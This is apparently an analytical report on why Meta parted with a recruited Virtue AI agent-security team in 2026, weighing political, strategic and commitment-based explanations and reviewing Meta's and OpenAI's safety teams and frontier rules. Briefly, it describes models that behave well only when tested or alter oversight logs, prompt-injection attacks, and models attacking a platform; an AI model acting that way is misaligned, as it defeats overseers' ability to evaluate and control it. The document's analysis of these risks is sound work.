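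Zuckerberg was the main author of the accord. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, the idea came up when Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft while Huang gathered support. Politico had five sources, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Semafor had three sources, so this account is much better supported than the one about the August phone call.

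Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that the accord was "a start", and Amodei used the same words. They may have wanted different next steps, since Amodei had just called for a coordinated slowdown that Zuckerberg opposed. Sacks treated the matter as more or less finished and congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility". Six weeks after the call about a national regulator, Zuckerberg had persuaded Meta's main rivals to sign a voluntary alternative. Sacks had recommended something similar in August, when he praised film studios for using their own standards to keep the government out.

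### What has happened since

Zuckerberg's access to the White House may since have become less useful. In early November, after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, the White House canceled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). The article's headline called the election results "anti-AI".

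The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, two months after the Virtue AI team's exit. The White House announced that six companies, including Meta, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Meta's promise to form a team doesn't mean that it lacked one after letting the Virtue AI team go, since Anthropic, which has had safety teams for years, made the same commitment. Meta may also be able to meet the deadline by regrouping people it already employs.

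Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, presumably including Meta's most capable ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, the kind of delay Zuckerberg's August essay warned about. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Meta might dislike the evaluators, but the liability rule would strengthen one of the two incentives that Zuckerberg's case for self-regulation relies on. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and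 sets no binding federal safety standards.

Meta was already subject to binding AI rules in Europe when the Virtue AI staff left. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For Meta, 3% would be billions of dollars. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, and named Anthropic and OpenAI but not Meta. Gold's sentence about the exit mentions only Washington, but the Commission's powers gave Meta at least as good a reason to keep people who could find faults in its models.

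### Whether Washington explains the exit

A company trying to persuade politicians that it can police itself has good reason to keep its safety staff, at least until attention has moved elsewhere. Yet news that Meta was parting with people whom journalists called AI safety experts came three days after Zuckerberg had described the accord's layers of control to reporters. If Meta had been making the decision on political grounds, it would surely have preferred to wait. Perhaps it had changed its plans and accepted the embarrassment, or perhaps the relationship had broken down so badly that it couldn't wait.

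This argument depends on the dates, however, and the only known date is that of Semafor's article. Gold's story was an exclusive, so Meta probably didn't choose the day it appeared. The company could have made the decision weeks earlier, even before the state dinner at which Zuckerberg and Johnson talked. A reporter already asking about Meta and AI safety that week was also well placed to hear about the departures, which might fully explain why the two stories came out so close together.

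Washington was so busy with AI that summer that almost any departure would have seemed connected to events there. Every day in August and September fell within about a week of at least one of these: the August meetings on testing, the phone call, Sacks's podcast, the press reports about the call, Zuckerberg's post, his comments of late September and the accord.

Another difficulty with Gold's interpretation is that Meta's position on regulation looks fairly settled. From August until the accord, Zuckerberg supported voluntary measures and resisted compulsory ones. Critics accuse him of changing his positions to suit the political climate. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg changed course several times on policing misinformation. That history makes it plausible that Meta would drop a safety project once it stopped being useful, but it concerns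 social media, and Zuckerberg's public statements on AI in these months show no similar reversal.

Meta could still have been unsure how to organise its safety work internally, whatever it was telling politicians. It had already published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them, but such rules don't determine who does the testing or whom they report to. Other parts of its AI strategy were changing quickly, as Zuckerberg's retreat from Project OT had shown. A company that reverses itself on that scale could easily hire a security team under one plan and lose interest in it under the next. Nothing suggests that politics caused the reversal, though, and the same turmoil also makes it more likely that the working arrangement simply failed.

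The policy debate in Washington could have contributed to the dismissal if Meta had hired the team partly to reassure officials after the June intervention against Anthropic's models. By late September a voluntary accord looked more likely than a strict regulator, so that reassurance mattered less. But Meta had promised internal controls in that accord, and people who build red-teaming tools and guardrails are well suited to providing them, so it would have been an odd time to decide that their skills were unnecessary.

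Meta could also have been moving its testing to outsiders. In the September post, Zuckerberg called using independent evaluators "industry best practice" and hoped for more of them, and Meta's own employees can't evaluate it independently. But the post also said MSL already used outside evaluators in several areas, so this was hardly a new policy, and a company still needs its own staff to fix the problems outsiders find.

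The release of Muse suggests a more mundane explanation. The Virtue AI staff arrived in late June, probably while Meta was holding the agent back to work on its security, and news of their exit came within about a month of its launch. Meta may have wanted the team's help in getting Muse ready and had less for it to do afterwards, or the two sides may have disagreed about how much more work the agent needed. This is a guess, because Zuckerberg credits nobody in particular with the security work in his post. If it is right, Meta's safety plans changed that autumn mainly because of a product launch rather than the calls for regulation.

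## The third reading: Meta's commitment to safety is weakening

On the third reading, Meta dismissed the Virtue AI team because safety work had lost standing inside the company, and this showed up in daily work as a clash of work styles. After Muse launched, the people whose job was to find faults in it might have seemed less worth keeping.

No named commentator is known to have made this argument about the exit. Gold came closest in writing that Meta was still shaping its strategy, but that strategy could become stricter or laxer. 전 quoted no critic. Eleven days after Gold's story, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that often criticises AI companies, published the newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The exit was not among its three announced topics, which were the accord, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down,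 and a free online course.

This silence counts only slightly against the reading. Few outlets covered the exit, and critics of the industry had bigger things to criticize that autumn. When OpenAI's Superalignment team fell apart in May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to products. Nobody from Virtue AI has given a similar account, so the reading has to be inferred from how Meta has treated its safety and risk staff in the past.

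A company can weaken its commitment to safety without changing its published principles, by giving the people who raise objections fewer colleagues, less time or less power to delay a launch. Since 2022, Meta has made several decisions that could have had this effect.

### The teams Meta broke up in 2022 and 2023

In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which considered how the company's products might do harm. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that a Meta vice president had praised the team only a year earlier. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others, who worked with product groups on new features. Meta told the newspaper that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it did not guarantee them jobs.

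Meta also shut down its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team's members came from civil rights, engineering, AI research and policy, and its main task was to make Meta's AI safe for consumers, according to CoinGeek's *Meta shuts down its responsible AI team following internal restructuring*. The Verge reported at the time that the team examined, among other things, whether Meta had trained its models on sufficiently diverse data. A model trained on very little text in some dialect, for example, may delete harmless posts written in it. This work is AI safety in a broad sense, but it is quite different from addressing frontier risk or defending agents against attackers.

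Meta did not publish the team's size. The Information first reported that some members joined the group building generative AI products and others moved to AI infrastructure projects. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta wanted to "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". No new team took over the work as a whole, so if it continued, it presumably did so as part of the product groups' existing work.

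ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* argues against the decision. It concedes that Meta's explanation makes some sense, but counts the company among a growing number of firms "to dance dangerously with AI safety concerns". Microsoft, for example, had laid off an AI ethics team that March.

Both the concession and the worry are reasonable. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines. A safety researcher who sits with the developers will probably hear about it within days, while a separate team may find out a week before launch, when the problem is harder to fix. But the researcher's performance review is now written by a boss who has promised a launch date, while the separate team's boss has made no such promise. Moving people closer to products gives them better information but makes it harder for them to object. Which effect matters more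 depends on whether they can still appeal to someone above the product manager, and Meta never explained whether the Responsible AI staff could.

The team may not have had much power to lose. Earlier in 2023, Business Insider had reported that layoffs had left it a shell, and that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could act. If so, the break-up only formalized damage that had already happened. That would be worse for Meta's record than the November headlines, because it would mean Meta did not have an effective team to dissolve.

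### The risk-review cuts of October 2025

Meta made two sets of cuts in the same week of October 2025 that are easy to confuse. *Meta Cuts About 600 AI Roles, Automates Compliance*, a news summary, covers both under one headline. The larger set, roughly 600 jobs in Wang's AI division, is weak evidence about Meta's commitment to safety. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* connected those cuts with Zuckerberg's reported unhappiness at the progress of Meta's AI teams and the low uptake of its Llama models among developers.

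The smaller set of cuts matters more here because it affected reviewers who checked new products and features for possible harm before release. Meta eliminated more than 100 of these compliance roles as it automated parts of its risk and privacy review. Part of this work is legally required. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which came with a $5 billion penalty, requires Meta to review every new or changed product for privacy risks and document its decisions.

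The new process had been in preparation for months. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

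When it made the cuts, Meta argued that automated checks are more consistent than manual ones. This is probably true, since two tired reviewers can easily reach different conclusions about the same feature, while software applies fixed rules the same way each time. But consistency only helps when the rules cover the problem. For example, an agent might read a user's messages to schedule meetings. On the questionnaire, the product team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new data, since Meta already stores the messages. The agent then puts "oncology, 3 pm" into a calendar that the user shares with colleagues. An experienced reviewer might have asked who else can see the calendar. The software would miss the problem every time until someone added that question.

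Some people inside Meta had the same concern, that automated systems would miss subtle regulatory and safety problems. The summary doesn't name them or give an example of a failure. The remaining reviewers' workload is also hard to judge, because there is no public figure for how many reviewers Meta employed before the cuts. Losing 100 would have removed two-thirds of a staff of 150 but a tenth of a staff of 1,000, which is about the same proportion as Meta's general layoffs the following spring.

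The 2025 cuts support the third reading better than any other case. In 2022 and 2023, Meta could reply that most of the people were still there and doing related work. In 2025, it removed the jobs, encouraged those affected to apply for other positions, and gave product teams more of the job of reviewing their own products. Instant decisions can't delay a launch the way a reviewer whose approval is required can.

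### The Virtue AI team as the latest case

Trust and safety staff outside Meta's AI division were also under strain by the time Virtue AI's people arrived. A week before news of the hiring, Orosz (2026) reported in *Big implications of US banning Anthropic's new model, Fable* that Meta's Integrity teams, which work to keep scams, fake accounts and harmful posts off its platforms, had already been stretched before the spring cuts and transfers. Orosz also reported that non-engineering teams had lost more than 10% of their staff.

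The internal post that Axios saw called keeping AI systems safe "foundational", but news broke about three months later that the people hired on that basis were leaving. One would expect a company that considers safety foundational to announce a replacement for the team, or at least to name the person now responsible. Stone did neither when he assured Gold that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

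The argument is roughly that Meta's reorganisations have repeatedly reduced the number of people whose main job was to find problems and tell product groups about them. In just over four years, the company closed two teams that existed to think about harm, cut more than 100 people who reviewed products for potential harm, and parted with a group it had recruited to protect its agents. Each time it gave an organisational reason, such as closeness to products, consistency or work styles. Each reason is believable by itself, but none explains why reorganisations at Meta so often have this result. If the company valued such people highly, the argument goes, it would sometimes reorganise in their favour.

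The dismissal matters more at Meta than it would at another company because Zuckerberg argued in September that each developer should decide for itself how fast it can safely go. Under that approach, a developer's own staff are the main people who can tell it to slow down. If Meta has fewer staff who can do that, or if they are less independent, the case for leaving the decision to Meta is weaker.

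### Whether the cases belong together

The list is weaker evidence of a decline than it seems, because closures are more likely to make news than other changes. Journalists seldom report that Meta has added five people to a red team, and they would hardly have noticed if the Responsible AI staff had done their best work after joining the product groups. Hiring the Virtue AI team is itself evidence against a decline, since Meta could have kept buying the team's software instead. The company may well have made similar hires that nobody reported. Establishing a decline would require yearly counts of the people doing safety work at Meta, which the company doesn't publish.

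The units also did different work. The Responsible Innovation team worried about the social effects of apps, the Responsible AI team largely about how models treat their users, and the risk reviewers about privacy and other compliance. Virtue AI's people knew how to attack and defend agents. A company could lose interest in the social effects of its apps and still care a great deal about securing its agents, because a hacked agent drives customers away and a biased one often doesn't. No single manager made all these decisions, either. Meta broke up the first two teams before Wang's division existed. The risk-review cuts took place in the compliance organisation under Michel Protti, while Li and Song reported to Friedman. The cases do have Zuckerberg in common, since he has controlled Meta throughout, but it is not known whether he had any part in letting the Virtue AI team go.

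Closing a unit also doesn't necessarily end its work. The privacy reviews are the clearest example, because Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires them, whoever or whatever carries them out. The 2023 case is less clear, since the people stayed but outsiders could no longer see how they spent their time. The Virtue AI team's work is even harder to trace. Meta had its own security staff before June, so others may have taken over the work immediately, or the team may have started work in the summer that stopped when they left.

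Bo Li's views complicate this argument. Li also wanted safety staff to work alongside developers, which is almost the same reason Meta gave for dispersing the Responsible AI team. An outsider who approves of integration when Li recommends it can't treat it as a retreat when Meta does it. The two approaches could still differ in practice, because Li's also requires authority over other people's designs. If Meta offered the team a place alongside developers but no such authority, that would support the third reading very strongly. But nobody has reported what authority the team had.

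The record also fits a consistently low commitment better than a falling one. A weakening commitment must once have been stronger, but by 2022 Meta was already closing a team of this kind a year after praising it. The company may have a long-standing habit of setting up such groups when they help its products or reputation and dissolving them when priorities change. If so, the October exit followed that pattern and gives no reason to expect Meta's models to become less safe than they were in June.

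If safety had been steadily losing ground at Meta since 2022, it is odd that the company recruited a whole team for it in June 2026. Meta may have wanted the reassurance of having the team more than the team's work. Or the people who wanted the team, perhaps including the writer of the internal post, may have lost an argument with others over the summer. The second explanation would be a weakening in the full sense, because it would mean that safety's supporters had lost influence within months. Colleagues who stayed at Meta would know about such a dispute, and more than 20 people talked to Reuters about Project OT. No comparable account of the Virtue AI team's summer has appeared in the two months since it left, though far fewer people would have known about it.

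## Where the readings disagree and how much one departure can show

The three readings agree on what happened but differ on why. Answers to four questions would make it much easier to choose between them: what Meta and the team disagreed about, whether the team did frontier safety work or product security, whether others took over its work, and how unusual such an exit is at Meta. The table lists the expected answers under each reading.

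| | A working arrangement failed | Meta's safety strategy was unsettled | Meta's commitment was weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they disagreed about | Habits, pace, who makes decisions | What Meta wanted the team for | How much risk to accept before a launch |
| Kind of work | Either kind | One kind in June, another by autumn | Frontier safety, or security work that could delay a product |
| Who does the work now | Colleagues who took it over quickly | Nobody for a while, or outside evaluators | Fewer people, or people with less power to object |
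| How unusual the exit is | Common among recruited teams of every kind | Common wherever Meta's plans changed | More common among safety teams than others |

More than one reading may be right, since a team that joins while plans are unsettled is also more likely to clash with its new colleagues.

### What the disagreement was about

Meta has mentioned only work styles, a phrase that could also cover a disagreement over risk. One way to tell is to ask whether the same disagreement would have arisen over work unrelated to safety. Suppose a product manager refused to give the team two more weeks to test an agent that pays people's bills. The disagreement was about pace if the manager also refused extra time to designers and translators, but about safety if the designers usually got it.

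The best evidence would be an account from either side that named a specific decision, such as a test the team wanted but could not run, or a launch that went ahead over its objections. Supporting the unsettled-strategy reading would instead require conflicting descriptions of the team's job from June and September.

Virtue AI's team knew before joining Meta that product teams are impatient. According to Leiphone, its customers included product managers at large technology companies who had to weigh a quick launch against security risks. Virtue AI judged its own tools partly by how many false alarms they raised, how much they slowed a system down and whether they helped customers launch sooner. The team is therefore unlikely to have been shocked that Meta wanted to ship quickly. This makes a quarrel about pace alone a little less plausible, although working for impatient product teams is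 harder than selling to them.

### Frontier safety or product security

Frontier safety staff at an AI developer typically test unreleased models for abilities that could cause severe harm, and their results can delay a release. Product security staff protect users of products such as a shopping agent with access to its owner's card number.

Virtue AI's products mostly did the second job. Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents* describes a package for agents that used more than 100 of the startup's own attack strategies. It also checked the servers that connect agents to outside tools, raised an alert when an agent broke a company's rules, and kept a record for auditors. The startup's guardrail, VirtueGuard, screened text, images, video, audio and code. According to Leiphone, banks and insurers were the first customers to consider such tools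 necessary, because they hold sensitive data and answer to strict regulators.

The team's position at Meta supports the same reading. Li and Song reported to Friedman, who oversaw AI products. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Meta moved its metaverse head, Vishal Shah, to lead AI product under Friedman. Koyejo's position in the fundamental research lab is harder to interpret.

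Some evidence points the other way. Virtue AI had also evaluated models and agents for leading AI developers, and such evaluations can cover frontier risks. Leiphone says these developers faced "frontier risks" earlier than other customers, but its examples are mostly agent security problems, such as prompt injection (hidden-instruction attacks).

Li also thought that alignment and security had become hard to separate. An agent might read a file, call a tool, write some code and change a setting. Each step can look reasonable on its own, but together they expose a database. A tester who examines the whole sequence can find this flaw whether an attacker planned the steps or the model arrived at them by itself. The team could therefore have used its existing skills in some kinds of frontier work, especially on models that hack autonomously.

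The team's work was clearly more likely to be product security than frontier testing. A safety report on one of Meta's models that credited the team with frontier tests would change this assessment, as would evidence that its members had a say in whether to release a model. If they worked only on product security, their departure could still show that Meta had become less careful about protecting people who use its agents, but it would show almost nothing about how the company handles the risks of biological weapons or deceptive models.

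Labels can't settle this question, as an earlier case at OpenAI shows. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other groups. "Alignment" suggests research on controlling AI, but TechCrunch, in a passage that the website Ftrain quotes, described a team meant to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and to its own employees. Yet the web address of the same TechCrunch article describes a team that "focused on safe and trustworthy AI development". Anyone listing safety-team closures from names and links would probably include this one.

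### Who does the work now

Meta still has agents to protect, so on any reading someone should be doing at least part of the team's former work. The readings differ on how many people do it, how soon they started, and whether they can delay a launch. The name of the person responsible would be some evidence, but a comparison of two releases would be better. It would show how many attacks testers tried on an agent before each release, how many serious flaws they found, and how many of those Meta fixed before the public got access.

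A handover can also be complete on paper and still lose expertise. Suppose Meta has kept a copy of the team's attack library. Its engineers could run the old attacks on every new version of an agent, and the agent would withstand more of them as developers fixed the known weaknesses. But attackers keep inventing new methods, and the people best placed to add those to the library would have gone. To judge whether the improving results showed real progress, one would have to know whether anyone was still writing new attacks.

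### How unusual the exit is at Meta

Choosing between these readings requires knowing what share of recruited safety teams leave Meta within a few months, and what share of other recruited teams do. Dreamer is the obvious comparison, because Meta recruited its team to build agents rather than secure them. The Virtue AI exit would look more like a judgement on safety work if Dreamer's people and other recruited product teams mostly stayed, but like ordinary trouble with team hires if those teams broke up too. Existing research shows that staff who arrive with a startup leave unusually often, but it counts individual departures rather than whole teams leaving together.

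News reports are a poor substitute for such a count, partly because they can get the length of a stay wrong. Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026), a French report on Emily Dalton Smith, who ran Meta's internal AI tools, says in its headline that she was already quitting two months after she arrived. She had been at Meta for eleven years and was new only to her latest job, so a count of quick departures based on headlines would record her stay as two months.

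### When an exit is a signal

An event is evidence that a company's commitment has weakened only if it is more likely when commitment has weakened than when it hasn't. How rare or dramatic the event is doesn't matter by itself. Even if only one company in a hundred loses a security team this way, the loss isn't evidence of carelessness if careful companies lose teams as often as careless ones.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *W* stand for "Meta's commitment to safety has weakened" and *E* for "a recruited security team leaves within a few months". In the form that uses odds, the rule is:

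$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(\text{not } W \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid \text{not } W)}$$

The left side is the odds that commitment has weakened, given the exit. The first fraction on the right is the odds before hearing of the exit. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the exit is if commitment has weakened than if it has not.

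These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for Meta. Suppose someone thought before October that there was a 40% chance that Meta's commitment to AI safety had weakened, which is odds of 2 to 3. Suppose also that a team like this one has a 10% chance of leaving early if commitment has weakened and a 5% chance if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the departure raises the odds to 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%.

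The same calculation works with a hypothetical 1,000 companies in Meta's position. Commitment has weakened at 400 of them, and 40 of those lose a team. It hasn't weakened at the other 600, but 30 of those also lose a team. Commitment has therefore weakened at 40 of the 70 companies that lose a team, which is the same 57%.

If turnover at the company is high for everyone, the chance of an early exit without any weakening might be 8% instead of 5%. Then 48 of the 600 companies that haven't weakened lose a team, along with 40 that have, so the estimate rises only from 40% to about 45%. The exit is much less informative in this case because it would have been almost as likely without any weakening. Meta's layoffs, its reorganisations and the recent launch of Muse all raise the chance of an exit without weakening. They may also raise the chance of an exit with weakening, but the exit becomes weaker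 evidence only if the two chances move closer together.

The 8% could also be an average of two groups, because "commitment has not weakened" covers both companies that have always taken safety seriously and companies that never did. If the 600 include 300 of each, and the chance of an early exit is 5% at the serious companies and 11% at the others, the average is 8%, which gives 45% again. An early exit therefore does little to distinguish a company that has become careless from one that has been careless for years, even if it distinguishes both from a careful company quite well.

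The starting estimate matters too. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who trusted Meta and began at 20% should move to 33%, while a critic who began at 60% should move to 75%. Both have updated correctly on the exit, but they still disagree about as much as before.

### Exits make news and continuity does not

The same rule applies to teams that stay. With the original 10% and 5% chances of departure, a team has a 90% chance of staying if commitment has weakened and a 95% chance if it hasn't. A team staying is therefore slight evidence against weakening, and lowers a 40% estimate to just under 39%. Hardly anyone makes this adjustment, because no news site would report that a security team had stayed.

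If Meta had eleven teams of this kind, and one left while ten stayed in the same few months, a reader who heard only about the exit would raise their estimate from 40% to 57%. A reader who counted all eleven teams would end at about 44%, assuming that one team's decision didn't influence another's. The small adjustments for the ten teams that stayed add up to cancel most of the effect of the exit.

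This doesn't make Gold's report misleading, since an exit is worth reporting whatever its cause. But any company with enough teams will lose one now and then, so such reports would keep accumulating even if the company's commitment to safety never changed.

### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has lost or reorganised safety teams several times, and in two cases outsiders later learned much more than they have about Virtue AI. The earlier case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that point. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024.

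Leike's public complaint about OpenAI's priorities included a claim that others could check, that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Within a week, Fortune (2024) listed OpenAI's recent troubles, including the news that the company had not given the team the computing power it had promised. That August, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as humans across the board) were "being increasingly marginalized". He saw the removal of three safety-minded board members in 2023 as a turning point, but admitted that he didn't know what had happened behind the scenes.

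An account like Leike's can be much stronger evidence than the departure itself. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a Virtue AI founder said Meta had refused to let the team run important tests, and that such a statement is ten times as likely if commitment has weakened as if it hasn't. Someone at 57% after the exit would move to 93%, and someone at 45% would move to 89%. The gap due to their different assumptions about turnover would shrink from 12 points to 4.

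The second case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. Calcalist reported that OpenAI presented the change as a way to build safety more deeply into development.

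OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web, Constantin's publication, that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

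Both sides agreed that senior staff now looked after separate subjects, but not on whether those people still formed a team. Constantin's original article had objected that no single team now had a view of all those subjects, and OpenAI's answer implies that at least one executive does. Outsiders know whom to ask about the new arrangement, but they still can't tell whether it catches as many dangers as the old one.

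The correction did not reach everyone who had heard the claim. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, qualified the claim with "reportedly". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), presents the closure as fact and doesn't mention the denial. The entry dates from 16 August, two days before The Next Web published OpenAI's reply. An AI system wrote the summary and classified the event as a hazard because less oversight could plausibly lead to harm. A researcher who used the monitor to count safety-team closures would include this one and would find no entries for teams that continued operating.

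The Virtue AI exit is more certain than the Preparedness closure in one respect, because Meta itself confirmed that it was letting people go, but less is known about it in most others. Unlike Leike, no founder has made a specific complaint that other employees could support. Meta has not named anyone who now does the work, whereas OpenAI named an executive and listed three areas of responsibility within about a day of The Next Web's article. No second news organisation has published its own reporting on the exit that Meta would have to answer.

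A dispute at OpenAI a week after Gold's story shows how much more outsiders learn when both sides speak. OpenAI had dismissed several AI safety researchers, who said publicly that the dismissals would make others in the field afraid to raise concerns. The company responded that the researchers had committed a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The accounts conflict, but journalists can investigate both.

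The silence of Virtue AI's founders is slight evidence that Meta's commitment to safety has not weakened, because people who leave over safety are probably more likely to say so. Suppose there was a 20% chance that one of them would have complained publicly by now if the commitment had weakened, and a 5% chance if it hadn't. Their silence would then lower the estimated probability that it had weakened from 57% to about 53%. The reduction should be smaller if the researchers OpenAI dismissed are right that such firings frighten safety staff.

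## What Meta's documents, tests and incidents show about its safety work

Meta has published far more about its models than about the Virtue AI team. In April 2026 it issued new rules for its most capable models, and it has since released safety reports on several of them. An outside panel graded the company's practices in July, and two security failures became public in June and August. Nearly all of this predates Semafor's 2 October report, so it mostly describes the safety work that the team joined. The most useful later evidence comes from Muse Wonder, a model Meta launched ten days after news of the team's exit.

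### Meta's rules for its most capable models

In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI developers voluntarily promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. In 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. On 8 April 2026 Meta announced a replacement in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

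Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could cause them. One disaster is a cyberattack that kills many people or causes major financial losses. A model might contribute by finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that human experts would need a month or more to find, so testers check how close it comes to doing that. Another disaster is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little skill. For this, testers check, among other things, whether the model has graduate-level scientific knowledge and can explain it to a beginner.

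Loss of control needs different tests, because a model could cause harm without anyone misusing it. Meta asks whether it could lose its ability to understand a model before deployment or to oversee it while it runs. For instance, Meta would misjudge a model that behaved well only when it detected a test, and it couldn't properly oversee one that altered the logs its supervisors read. Meta considers loss of control about as likely with a model used only inside the company as with one it has released.

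Meta's frontier framework applies only to disasters that meet four criteria. The disaster must be plausible, catastrophic, and impossible today without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If a shopping agent leaked ten thousand customers' card numbers, the leak would be serious, but banks could cancel the cards, and thieves stole card numbers long before AI. Meta handles such cases through other processes, so the framework covers little of the product security that Virtue AI was known for.

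Meta's experts first test a model with its safeguards off and assign it one of three risk levels. The most important change since 2025 is at the top level.

| Risk level | What puts a model there (2026) | What Meta does (2026) | What Meta promised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Deploy it | Release it |
| High | It could contribute substantially if deployed | Deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Withhold it until safeguards reduce the risk |
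| Critical | It could contribute substantially while still in development, or would uniquely enable a catastrophe in a way Meta cannot prevent | Continue development only if the risks are within acceptable levels | Stop development |

Suppose a new model could guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. Meta would rate its risk as high. It might then train the model to refuse to help with that work, add a guardrail that screens questions about biology, and restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Testers would try to get past these protections. If the testers failed, Meta could rate the remaining risk as moderate and release the model.

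The second rating is only as reliable as the attempt to break the safeguards, and Virtue AI's people were good at attacking safeguards. Their departure could therefore matter somewhat more for frontier risk than you would expect from the startup's product list. But Meta had rated models this way before it hired them, so it didn't depend on them for the method.

Under the 2025 rules, Meta had to stop developing a model that reached the critical level and argue for restarting later. Now it can continue if it has completed its risk assessment and has safeguards that it considers sufficient. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and it decides what is practicable.

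Other changes made the rules stricter. A model can now be rated critical for what it might do during development, before any release. Meta also promises to publish a safety report with each major release, a description of how each model should behave, and test results comparing the model's actual behavior with that description. It is setting up a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously and promises not to retaliate against them.

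The division that builds the models also makes the final decision on deploying them. Wang, as chief AI officer, oversees the whole process, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out. One passage of the framework allows either of them to approve a model for deployment, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Meta also has a company-wide risk review, which it partly automated in 2025, and a board that oversees compliance. But the executive responsible for launching competitive models also decides whether they are safe enough to launch. Employees' anonymous reports also go to him, the director and an internal governance group.

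The framework supports the third reading, a weakening commitment, in one respect, because Meta weakened its clearest promise to stop. But Meta made that change two months before it hired the Virtue AI team, and it added a new category of risk at the same time. Meta was also not alone, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

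The rules fit the second reading less well. By June Meta had written down which catastrophic risks it would test for and who would decide, so its strategy for frontier risk was reasonably settled on paper. If Meta was unsure what it wanted from the Virtue AI team, it was more likely unsure how to protect agents in ordinary use, which the framework mostly leaves to other processes.

### The safety reports on the Muse models

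Meta's first report under the new framework, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, accompanied the Muse Spark model in April 2026. It covers the three catastrophic risks, the model's general behaviour and its handling of harmful content. Meta found elevated risks before adding safeguards but judged the remaining risk acceptable for a model running inside Meta AI, its assistant.

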